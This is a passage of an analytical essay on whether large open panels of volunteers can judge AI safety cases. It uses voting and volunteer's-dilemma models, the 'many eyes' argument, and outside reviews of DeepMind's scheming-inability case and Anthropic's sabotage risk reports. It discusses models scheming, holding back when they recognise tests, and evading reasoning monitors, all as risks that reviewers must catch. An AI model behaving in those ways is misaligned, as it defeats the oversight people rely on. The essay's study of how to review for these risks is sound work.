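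If the uninformed reviewers all follow their hunch and approve, one of their votes can decide the outcome only when others have voted to reject. Only informed reviewers would reject, and only because the claim is false. An uninformed approval therefore decides the outcome only when it is a mistake, even though the claim is probably true. Likewise, if the uninformed reviewers all reject, one of their votes decides the outcome only when the claim is true. They do best to abstain and leave the decision to whoever knows the answer.

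Feddersen and Pesendorfer also allow for partisans, who want one side to win whatever the facts. In their model, large elections still almost always produce the winner that a fully informed electorate would choose, often with a large share of people abstaining. However, the informed voters don't have to work for their knowledge, so the model explains who should vote but not who would do the studying.

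Most volunteers know something but are not certain. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) gives each voter a level of expertise anywhere between 50% and 100% accuracy. People vote if their expertise is above some threshold and otherwise abstain. The threshold stays well below 100% even in a huge group, where a moderately informed person can count on thousands of others who know more. If all levels of expertise are equally common, it is 71%, and about 59% of people vote.

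This is because a mistaken vote is only somewhat more likely to change the result than a correct one. About 85% of those who vote in this example are right, or 5.8 right votes for every wrong one. The right side is therefore more often one vote ahead than one vote behind, which gives a mistaken vote more chances to change the result. In a large group, a mistaken vote is about 2.4 times (the square root of 5.8) as likely to do so as a correct one. People should therefore vote if they are at least 2.4 times as likely to be right as wrong, which means being at least 71% accurate. The factor stays the same in larger groups because the lead and its variance grow at the same rate.

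McMurray also tried a case in which even the best-informed voter is right only 51% of the time, and 56% of people still voted. This level of participation is the best for the group. Compelling everyone to vote would make the decision worse, and so would turning away people with modest expertise. An organiser who admits only recognised experts to a panel may therefore lose useful opinions.

There is some evidence that real voters defer to others in this way. McMurray (2010), in *Empirical Evidence of Strategic Voter Abstention*, used American election surveys to rank people within their own state by education, age, income and political knowledge. People who ranked higher were more likely to vote. Once McMurray took their rank into account, their absolute level of information made no significant difference. The pattern also appeared among people who had voted for president and could vote for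 governor or senator on the same ballot, so the effort of getting to the polls cannot explain it. The evidence is indirect, though, and survey respondents often say they voted when they did not. The experiments in which uninformed people voted although they were free to abstain also count against it. Knowing where one ranks is even harder on an open panel of strangers.

A few people who vote when they should abstain can do a lot of harm. *Ignorance and Naivete in Large Elections* (Martinelli, 2011) models voters who can abstain and who differ in how much effort they need to become informed. If every voter is fully rational and some can learn with almost no effort, a tiny informed minority votes, nearly everyone else abstains, and the decision is almost certainly right. The paper then adds "naive" voters, who don't work out what other people's votes imply about the facts and who vote even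 when they have learned nothing. If becoming informed takes everyone some effort, the informed share of the electorate shrinks towards zero while the naive share stays the same. The votes then reflect the facts so weakly that uninformed rational voters stop abstaining too, and whichever option looked better at the start wins, so a safety case that most people expected to be sound would be approved.

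A large group can still reach the right answer despite some naive voters if a fixed share of its members get their information without effort. On a safety-case panel, these might be engineers who already know the pump controllers from work. A few people who can learn with little effort are enough when everyone else knows to keep quiet, but an open call probably needs a fixed share who already know the subject.

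### Reviewers moved by duty

All these models assume that reviewers weigh their effort against the chance of changing the result. Feddersen and Sandroni (2006), in *Ethical Voters and Costly Information Acquisition*, instead consider people who inform themselves because they think they ought to. Such a person can be understood as asking which rule would be best for everyone to follow, and then following it. On the 200x² curve with 1,001 reviewers, that rule is to spend about 2.4 hours on the case. A reviewer will follow it if doing their share is worth more to them than half a point, regardless of the pivot probability.

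Larger panels are then an advantage, because the best rule requires less of each person, about three quarters of an hour with 4,001 reviewers. Some of the people who volunteer to review a safety case without pay may well follow such a rule. But people can feel a stronger duty to take part than to study, and a panel that attracts such people gets more uninformed votes.

### Differences in skill

The most serious theoretical objection comes from Triossi, who let reviewers both differ in skill and choose how much to learn. Martinelli allowed only one of these at a time. When both are allowed, accuracy in large groups falls to 50% for most cost functions, including ones that would give partial accuracy if everyone were equally skilled.

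As the panel grows and p falls, fewer reviewers learn anything, and those who do learn less. The share who learn and the amount they learn are each roughly proportional to p, so the average x on the panel is roughly proportional to p² and shrinks like 1/N. That is too fast for the panel to stay better than a coin flip, which requires the average x to shrink no faster than 1/√N.

Suppose the most skilled reviewer faces the 200x² curve. Everyone else faces an extra charge for each percentage point of accuracy. This charge rises evenly as skill declines, reaching 0.4 points for the least skilled. On a panel of 1,001, about 63 people learn something, and right votes outnumber wrong ones by only 0.4 of a vote on average. The average lead is the same on a panel of 101, but luck typically shifts the lead by 10 votes on that panel and by 32 on the larger one.

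With these ordinary cost functions, Triossi found that a large group learns something only if the expected gains from being right are the same in both situations. Many reviewers would consider releasing a dangerous model much worse than delaying a safe one. Unless the odds that the model is dangerous happened to offset that difference, a large panel would learn nothing and vote for the safer-looking option.

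Triossi's model allows large groups to succeed, but the marginal cost of information must rise very slowly, both as a reviewer learns more and as one moves from the most skilled reviewers to slightly less skilled ones. Another remedy is to let only the most skilled people vote, with a cutoff that tightens as the population grows. This can lift accuracy above 50%, but accuracy approaches 100% only if C″(0) is zero for the most skilled. The excluded people would also benefit, so in principle they should be willing to abstain.

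### Initial leanings and fixed opinions

Martinelli's main results assume that reviewers initially favour neither option. Heese's *On Political Information and Culture* examines what happens when they lean one way, as they would if most safety cases were sound. Even when C′(0) and C″(0) are both zero, a bad equilibrium then exists alongside the good one. In the bad equilibrium, enough reviewers vote for the favoured option without studying to outweigh the informed votes, so that option almost always wins, even when it is wrong.

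If unstudied approvals put an unsound case far ahead, one more careful vote will hardly matter, so no reviewer can easily change the outcome alone. If other reviewers learned more, the vote on an unsound case would be closer and each person would have more reason to study. One reviewer's effort can therefore encourage another's, which is the opposite of free-riding. Heese found both equilibria in an example with only 21 voters and suggests that a group's culture determines which one it reaches. Two equally able panels could behave very differently if only one's members expect each other to read the case.

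Partisans cause a more limited problem. On a safety-case panel, they might be the developer's admirers or people who oppose every release. If 20% of a large panel always approves and 20% always rejects, accuracy falls from 65% to 59% on the 200x² curve but still approaches 100% on the 1,000x³ curve.

The two camps need not be the same size. If 30% always approve and 10% always reject, then in Martinelli's equilibrium a third of the open-minded reviewers reject without studying the case, which cancels the difference between the camps. This is hard to imagine in an open call, because the open-minded reviewers would have to know the size of both camps and be willing to vote against a case they had not read.

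### Very close votes

When C′(0) is zero, Martinelli's model also predicts that nearly every large vote will be close. Reviewers who expected a clear result would have little reason to learn, and if they learned that little, the result would not be clear. On the 1,000x³ curve, the panel of 1,001 splits about 520 to 481 on average.

If the case were unsound, 40 extra approvals from the developer's admirers would on average be enough to overturn a lead of 39 votes and pass it. A shared mistake would do more damage. If a persuasive summary made each reviewer three percentage points less likely to spot an unsound case, each would be right 49% of the time, and adding reviewers would make the panel more likely to approve the case. Even when the panel is right, a vote of 520 to 481 may not convince a chief executive.

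Votes can be one-sided when people already have good information. In McMurray's example where all levels of expertise are equally common, the winning side leads by about 70% of the votes cast. A vote of 900 to 100 on an open panel would therefore suggest that the answer was easy to see, or that most reviewers had relied on the same source. A thousand people each learning a little independently would not produce that result.

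### The first two minutes

The hopeful results depend on whether the first step in reviewing a safety case is both quick and useful. On the better curves, each member of a very large panel spends a couple of minutes on the case and forms an independent opinion that is right slightly more than half the time.

This is plausible for some reviewers and some claims. An engineer who knows pump controllers may need only a glance at the simulations, and somebody who has tested other models might see that the company never checked whether the assistant was holding back. For other work, such as rerunning a break-in, a little effort achieves nothing useful, so the fixed-cost model describes it better.

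The company's own summary is usually the quickest thing to read, and it gives every reviewer the same impression. In Martinelli's analysis, each reviewer gets a separate piece of evidence, and he notes that the analysis would change if they drew on the same sources. A thousand people could each spend two minutes on the summary and learn more about the company's argument without getting any better at finding its mistakes.

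An organiser could test this by giving volunteers a few minutes with safety cases whose flaws are known. Distinguishing a 52% success rate from guessing would take roughly 5,000 verdicts.

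## The view that one careful reader is enough

A vote of 520 to 481 is a problem only if the decision depends on the vote count. If one volunteer gets the coding assistant to break into a realistic copy of the water utility's control system, the company's top claim is in serious doubt, even if the other 1,000 reviewers approved it. Seen this way, review is a search for flaws, and an open call succeeds if it attracts one person who finds a fatal defeater and can demonstrate it to the decision-maker.

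### Best-shot goods

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets the level of the smallest contribution, as when neighbours each maintain a stretch of the same sea wall. With a best-shot good, everyone gets the level of the largest:

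X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Finding a particular flaw is close to a best-shot good, where the result depends only on the best single effort. If one reader checks the list of pump controllers thoroughly and 99 others glance at it, the group can learn everything the thorough reader learned. The other 99 do no harm as long as they keep quiet.

A whole safety case is harder to check, because it rests on many assumptions and any of them could be false. Suppose one of ten assumptions is false, and five careful readers each check one assumption at random. The chance that anyone checks the false one is only 41%. So although each separate check is a best-shot good, for which one careful reader is enough, confidence in the whole case is partly a weakest-link good, limited by the assumption that was checked least well.

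Best-shot goods also give people the strongest reason to leave the work to others, because only the best contribution counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that free-riding would be greatest for these goods and least for weakest-link goods, and their experiments confirmed the prediction.

### The "many eyes" argument

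Programmers know the optimistic view from a saying about open-source software, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The programmer Eric Raymond coined it in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, to explain why Linux worked so well even though hundreds of loosely organised people were changing it. He wrote more carefully that, with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly characterise almost every problem and somebody, often a different person, will find the fix obvious. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, told Raymond that finding the problem was the bigger challenge.

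Raymond argued that each extra person raises the chance that even the hardest bug is easy for someone, because people use the program differently and have different skills. He didn't claim that a crowd makes the bug itself simpler. He compared finding bugs this way to averaging many people's opinions, but the comparison is misleading because his argument depends on the best-matched person, not the average one.

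In a later chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (2002) explained why skill matters less for complicated bugs. Such a bug can produce several symptoms, each with many possible paths back to the cause. Nobody can tell beforehand which path is easiest, so many people searching at once may find the cause sooner than a few experts trying one path after another.

Two conditions in Raymond's account matter for safety cases. First, the contributors had selected themselves by using the software, learning how it worked and producing a plausible fix. Second, they could read the source code. Users without it tended to report surface symptoms and leave out the details a developer needed, and a volunteer who sees only a redacted safety case is in much the same position.

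Critics at Microsoft, which had a commercial interest in closed-source software, doubted that enough qualified people were reviewing open-source code. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) accepted that the law is probably true when qualified people inspect all of the code for security problems, but treated this as an assumption that needs checking. Slashdot's *Are All Bugs Shallow?* describes a later critique by Shawn Hernan, a Microsoft program manager. Hernan looked at Sardonix, a code-review project backed by the American defence research agency DARPA, and at a programme that scanned open-source code automatically, and concluded that there were perhaps too few reviewers.

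### When everyone waits for someone else

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes the basic difficulty. One volunteer is enough to benefit a whole group, but each member would rather somebody else volunteered.

Suppose a safety case contains a fatal flaw that any careful reader would find. Each of n readers gains b if someone finds it, and a careful reading costs the reader c, which is less than b. Let q be the probability that any one reader leaves the work to others. A reader's effort makes a difference only if the other n − 1 readers all do nothing, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. In an equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, the expected gain from reading must equal its cost:

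b · qⁿ⁻¹ = c

Solving for q and raising it to the power n gives the chance that nobody reads the case:

qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If the effort of reading equals a fifth of the benefit, the chance that nobody reads the safety case is 4% with two potential readers, 13% with five and 17% with ten. It approaches 20% as the group grows, even though any one person could prevent this by reading it.

The average number of members who read the case stays at about 1.6, whether the group has two members or a thousand. Being in a larger group doesn't benefit the members either, since each is on average exactly as well off as if they had always read the case themselves.

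Still, this is a much milder failure than the collapse in the voting models. The chance of being the only careful reader does not shrink towards zero as the group grows, because it must stay high enough to make reading worthwhile for somebody. In the earlier example, where a reader gives up 8 points for a benefit of 100, the chance that nobody reads never exceeds 8%.

Those figures assume that everyone knows there is a flaw to find. If only one case in ten has a fatal flaw, and a careful reader spots it 70% of the time, a benefit of 100 points shrinks to an expected 7. That is less than the 8 points of effort, so even a lone reader would not bother. Volunteers have less reason to check safety cases as developers get better at writing them.

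Laboratory evidence also contradicts part of Diekmann's prediction about group size. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were less likely to have no volunteers.

### When the work is easier for some people

The rising chance of failure depends on the readers being identical. Suppose instead that each knows their own cost but not the others', and reads the case if that cost is below some cutoff k. If F(k) is the share of people below the cutoff, then

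k = b · (1 − F(k))ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the benefit multiplied by the chance that nobody else reads. The table shows the chance that nobody at all reads the case, for three groups, each with an average cost of 20 points and a benefit of 100.

| Readers | Everyone's cost is 20 | Costs spread evenly from 0 to 40 | Costs spread evenly from 10 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
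| 3 | 8.9% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 9.4% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 19.7% | 1.6% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 0.2% | 10.0% |

If all readers are identical, the chance that nobody else reads must stay at 20%, because otherwise everyone would strictly prefer to read or everyone would strictly prefer not to. If reading takes some people more effort than others, only a person at the cutoff between reading and not reading has to be indifferent. A larger group contains more people who find the work easy, so the cutoff falls, and the chance of failure eventually falls with it. If the effort is at least 10 points for everyone, the cutoff cannot fall below 10, and the chance of failure settles at 10%.

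Battaglini and Palfrey (2025), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, proved that members' average welfare always rises with group size, even where success becomes less likely. However burdensome the work would be for them, members end up about as well off as a person with the smallest possible burden who did the work alone. An open call might therefore save its volunteers a lot of effort while making it slightly more likely that a dangerous flaw gets through, and the flaw is all that would matter to people outside the group who drink the utility's water.

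Some cases need several careful readers, perhaps one who knows pump controllers and another who can tell whether the assistant was holding back. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, studied groups that succeed only if at least m of their n members contribute, where the effort of contributing can be arbitrarily close to zero. As the group grows, success becomes nearly certain if m rises more slowly than n^(2/3), even without an organiser. If m rises faster, a large enough unorganised group always fails. The number of specialists a safety case needs doesn't grow with the number of people who sign up, so this result favours open review, provided the right specialists are among them and some find the work very easy.

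### Waiting for a volunteer

Readers can wait to see whether someone else comes forward before deciding. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) modelled this problem in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*. In their model, everyone values the public good equally, but each person privately knows how much of a burden providing it would be for them. People who face a heavier burden wait longer, so the person who faces the lightest one volunteers first. A larger population is more likely to include someone who would find the work easy.

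Suppose that the effort needed to find the flaw is spread evenly across readers, from none to as much as finding it is worth, and that each day of delay takes about 1% off that value. In the equilibrium that Bliss and Nalebuff describe, the average wait with n readers is then 100/n days, or 20 days for five readers and one day for 100. If every reader's effort is at least 8% of the value, the average wait with 100 readers is almost ten days, and no number of extra readers can bring it below about nine. The wait stays this long because each reader holds out for someone keener, and a larger group gives them more people to hold out for.

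Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, objected that waiting games with no end date have infinitely many equilibria, including ones in which any given person volunteers immediately. They therefore gave each person a limited time horizon and assumed that everyone knows everyone else's costs and benefits. Each person then has a last date on which volunteering is worthwhile. Everyone can foresee that the person with the latest such date will eventually be the only one still willing to volunteer, so the others wait, and that person may as well start at once. Other things being equal, this is the person with the most to gain relative to the cost.

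A consultation on a safety case usually has a deadline, but potential reviewers who don't know each other rarely know who has the best reason to review it or who has already started. A reader who finishes the whole case without finding a flaw may never tell anyone.

Whether a larger crowd helps also depends on how hard the flaw is to find. In *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025), people choose how much effort to put into finding a fact, and anyone who finds it shares it with their contacts. More contacts mean more chances to hear the answer, but each person searches less. Ginzburg showed that which effect wins depends on h(x), the chance that a little more effort succeeds after x units have failed, divided by the cost of that extra effort. For a person who values the fact at v, the equilibrium condition is

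chance of not learning the fact = 1/(h(x) · v)

Having more contacts lowers x. If early effort is the most productive, as when checking an industry catalogue, h is higher at low effort, so people become better informed. If success comes only after long preparation, as when someone has to build a simulated utility before testing it, h is lower at low effort, so people become worse informed. Large crowds are therefore better suited to finding simple mistakes in a safety case than subtle ones. Ginzburg's voters care about making the right choice themselves, not about swaying a group decision, but this barely affects the reasoning.

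### How many careful readers a crowd contains

Perhaps some people will read the case carefully whatever the others do. If they make up 1% of those who join, and each would certainly find the flaw, the chance that at least one of n readers finds it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of readers are careful and any careful reader will find the flaw, the chance of finding it is 63% with 100 readers and 99% with 500. But suppose people become less careful in larger groups, and the careful share falls to 0.2% with 500 readers. There is still one careful reader on average, so the chance is still 63%. If the share falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size, to about 0.45%, the chance rises to 89%.

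When readers are identical, as in Diekmann's model, adding people to the group achieves almost nothing, since about 1.6 of them read the safety case at any group size. When readers' costs range from 0 to 40 points, the average number of careful readers rises from 1.4 in a group of two to about four in a group of 100 and six in a group of 1,000, even though their share of the group falls steeply.

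Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, looked for people who would volunteer even if someone else would do it. In groups of two to eight, all but one member received $10. Any of those who received it could offer to give up $1 or $4 to help the one who hadn't, and only the first to volunteer would pay. Between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible instant, which suggests that they wanted to be the one who helped. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the experimenters announced who had paid, and lowest when it cost $4 and the helper stayed anonymous.

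People like this have no reason to hold back in a larger crowd. Even if they make up only 15% of people, a random group of 20 would include at least one of them 96% of the time. But giving up $4 takes a few seconds, and the share fell when the price rose from $1 to $4. Far fewer than 15% might volunteer to spend a week rerunning break-ins.

### Contests with more entrants

Contests provide some evidence on whether adding people raises the best result. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analysed 9,661 software contests and found that competitors made less effort when they had more rivals, but that more entrants raised the chance of at least one outstanding solution. The loss of effort mattered more when problems had little uncertainty. It was smaller for highly uncertain problems, where the greater chance of an outstanding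 solution outweighed it and adding competitors improved the contest's overall performance.

A made-up example shows why uncertainty matters. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 entries is on average about a third of a standard deviation above the best of ten. Suppose that doubling the field from ten to 20 makes everyone try less hard and score 3 points lower. The best score then falls by about 1.4 points on average if the standard deviation is 5 points, but rises by about 3.6 if the standard deviation is 20.

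Looking for an unknown flaw in a safety case is probably closer to the uncertain kind of problem, since nobody knows beforehand which assumption is wrong or whose background will help, and that favours a large crowd. But the contest results apply most directly to a bounty that pays whoever finds the flaw first, where people hold back because extra rivals make them less likely to win. Volunteers hold back for a different reason, which is that they are more likely to benefit without working when there are more readers.

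### False alarms and hidden evidence

One careful reader is enough only if somebody recognises that the reader is right. Suppose each reader has a 4% chance of reporting a flaw that isn't real. On average, 100 readers will send in four false alarms, 500 will send in 20, and 5,000 will send in 200. In the earlier example, going from 500 readers to 5,000 raises the chance of finding the flaw by less than one percentage point, but somebody has to sort through ten times as many false alarms.

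Open-source projects leave this work to a small core of developers, typically one to three according to Raymond, with perhaps hundreds of contributors around them. Those developers want the software to work. A company's safety staff may be just as conscientious, but their employer could lose a release if they accept a report.

Some reports are easy to confirm, such as a working break-in that staff can repeat. It is much harder to confirm that the assistant recognised the tests and held back, or that the simulated utilities are too unlike real ones. Such a defeater might be correct and invalidate the safety case, yet still look to staff like another mistaken complaint.

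Unpublished evidence limits what any crowd can find. If 40% of fatal flaws are visible only in test transcripts that the developer withholds, even a million careful readers would have at most a 60% chance of finding a given fatal flaw. Volunteers who can use the assistant may find some of the hidden flaws by running their own tests, but they cannot discover that the developer left out a failed experiment.

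### What silence means

Suppose the consultation closes and nobody has reported a flaw. The case may be sound, or nobody may have read it properly.

Silence from readers is more reassuring when more of them are likely to be careful. Suppose the case is initially as likely to be sound as unsound, careful readers catch every flaw, other readers catch none, and nobody raises a false alarm. If each of 100 readers independently has a 1% chance of being careful, silence lowers the chance that the case is unsound from 50% to 27%. With 500 readers, that chance falls below 1%.

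However, the organiser has to know that 1% figure. Suppose there is an even chance that the call attracted no careful readers, perhaps because the case was too technical or every expert was busy. If 500 people then raise no objection, there is about a one-in-three chance that the case is unsound. The chance is the same with 5,000 people or five million, because a longer list of names doesn't show whether anyone read the case.

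A lack of reports can also discourage people from reading the case. A reader who arrives in the third week and sees no reports from 500 volunteers may conclude that the chance of a flaw is below 1%. With 100 points at stake, reading is then worth less than a point, so the reader reasonably decides not to bother. If the earlier volunteers reasoned the same way about one another, nobody has read the case, and it is as likely to be unsound as it was on the first day.

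## What it costs to judge a safety case

In the models of panels, the effort of studying a safety case is a parameter whose value has to be filled in. Since October 2025, outside reviewers have published several detailed reviews of real safety arguments, which give a rough idea of how much work a judgement takes and which problems turn up early.

### Four person-months for one round

The fullest account of the work is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers, most of whom belonged to Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, assessed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published in May 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case's top claim was that the model, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend.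 The case was mainly about scheming, the covert pursuit of such goals.

DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of the setting it runs in. It also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities, because the model did badly on tests of both.

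Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They relied on public documents. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project started, and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Between them, the reviewers knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case.

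They first studied the method, using a safety case framework called Assurance 2.0. Each member then read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the group wouldn't influence anyone's first impression. Over the next six weeks they examined the scope and logic of the case, drew up their own model of the system, worked out how it might cause harm, weighed the test results and checked the cited literature. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion.

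Four person-months is about 16 working weeks, compared with the one week assumed earlier for the coding assistant. Suppose one reviewer needed those 16 weeks to be right 70% of the time. On a panel of three where the other two were guessing, the work would be worthwhile only if the reviewer valued a right decision at about 160 weeks or more of their own time. On a panel of 1,001, the threshold would be about 3,200 weeks, or more than 60 years. The team shared the work, so each member gave only about 13 days.

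A routine review might well take less time. The team spent part of the three months learning the method, and a good deal more reconstructing material that DeepMind had not published, such as an analysis of how the system could cause harm. Barrett and colleagues think that with closer contact with DeepMind they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. But their four person-months covered only one round of review, with no reply from DeepMind and no follow-up review. Nobody knows how accurate the resulting judgement is, because there is no known correct answer to compare it with.

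The review also came late. DeepMind had limited the case to the model's immediate successors within four months, and the team's paper is dated April 2026, nearly a year after the case came out. Volunteers working one day a week would often finish after the release decision.

### What the team found

The top claim was too vague to test. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the case, so the team defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The team could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. It was also unclear whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and memory around it, and whether DeepMind had used the case in a release decision.

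Two members then checked the logic. Each took one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them, including that AI systems act faster than people and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. One of the new defeaters was that a model with no situational awareness could still cause harm if people supplied the relevant information in its prompt. The team also objected to how DeepMind had handled the ten it acknowledged, because it had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

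Some of the sources DeepMind cited gave less support than its argument needed. It cited two works as showing expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The team found that neither work establishes a minimum level, and that one also discusses failures that need no situational awareness. DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as support for the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the paper had only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

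The team offered two counter-examples to that claim. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code. The CrowdStrike crash is a good counter-example, but the Knight Capital loss is a weaker one because it was less than half of the team's $1 billion threshold.

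The tests had problems too. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests depended on the same step, changing a configuration file, so the team counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. It thought that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and that two others were weak evidence against it. The team concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model could not do these particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

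None of this means Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers set out to break the case, and they held it to the standard for a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have meant it as research. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and said the gaps reflected the state of the field.

### What the first reading caught

After their first reading, the six members pooled their notes into a list of doubts that already included many of these findings. They could also see by then that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, AI evaluation and safety engineering noticed more. All six had finished studying the method a week earlier, so these were not the first impressions of untrained volunteers.

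The number of readers and their experience can both matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that two experienced readers each have a 60% chance of noticing a certain defect and four newcomers each have a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of the six notices it is 90%, compared with 84% for the experienced readers alone and 34% for the newcomers alone. If an open call attracted many newcomers and no experienced readers, the newcomers would miss a lot, even on the easy parts.

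The first list included some good points that the team never had time to develop. One was that DeepMind had asked whether the model could scheme, but not whether it tended to. Another was that the case treated the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, although a model might have it in part.

Some of the later work was less productive. Two members used confirmation theory, which compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. They valued the discipline of the method but did not find the results directly useful. The reviewers seem to have found a large share of the problems in the first few days, so four person-months may be a poor guide to how much an extra week of review would add.

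### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, the nonprofit with the closest access to Anthropic, worked under quite different conditions when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases. It saw private material, and Anthropic staff answered its questions. METR describes its staffing only as "a small team", so the comparison has to be in calendar time.

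METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little sabotage risk, which is the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and some sample test data. It also had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions and interviewed one employee to check the answers.

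METR agreed that the risk was low, and its questions improved the report. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning, which people and software monitor for signs of trouble. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. METR still could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power used in training had grown between models.

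The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6 and took three weeks in February and March that year. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report and asked for more information on over two dozen points. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several supporting claims weak, partly because the model might recognise when it was being tested. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

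The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, but its correspondence with Anthropic was more useful. Anthropic's explanations led METR to drop some objections and downgrade others, and Anthropic disclosed that one set of experiments had methodological problems. An outside reader would not have known about those problems and might have kept pressing objections that Anthropic could answer.

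Anyone could have found one of METR's objections by comparing two public documents. The risk report said that none of 16 Anthropic employees surveyed believed that Opus 4.6 could, with better supporting software, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The system card for the same model reported that three had first called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic counted these five as saying no only after following up with them.

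The same survey was the main evidence in a section on automated research and development, which METR reviewed between 6 March and 27 April. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The model scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to show its limits, so the company relied mainly on its employees' opinions.

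METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why Anthropic's survey of its employees was inadequate. The lowest answer employees could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%. The survey's wording also suggested which answer Anthropic expected, and the company followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR also doubted, because of its earlier experiments, that people can judge how much AI affects their own work.

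METR also found gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had considered only full automation, but AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could also speed up progress enormously. Anthropic also hadn't explicitly argued that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. Correspondence then revealed that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question about the threshold, although the report had counted that person among those who said the model had not reached it.

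METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the model having been public for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. On the evidence in the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. People who follow the news get some of this outside evidence without effort, but only after the release that a safety case is meant to justify.

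### A judgement from published evidence

The remaining example involved no private access. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), the card has more than 200 pages. At two or three minutes a page, reading it once takes about seven to ten hours.

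Independent reviewers who used only the public evidence agreed that the judgement about chemical and biological capabilities was probably right. They were uneasy about how much it depended on the opinions of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. They also noticed that Anthropic had apparently not asked any outside group to assess these capabilities before release, although it had for some other risks.

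The reviewers' most specific criticism concerned an automated test in which models and people designed RNA sequences. The people had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the units of text in which models read and write. The reviewers compared the price of the tokens with the wages of suitable scientists and estimated that the people had received two to ten times more resources. If so, the model might have done better with more resources. The reviewers needed only a few published numbers to spot this problem, but finding out whether it affected the result would require running the test again.

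Outsiders can also compare several companies' documents without private access. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It was meant to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents were, not to evaluate the models.

### Sorting the tasks

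The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes outside assessments that check the developer's own work from those that apply independent methods. The first kind can include replicating tests, reviewing methods or reviewing the assessment as a whole. For an open call, it also matters how much work a reviewer must do before learning anything useful, and whether volunteers can get the material. The time estimates in the table are rough and assume the reader already knows something about AI testing.

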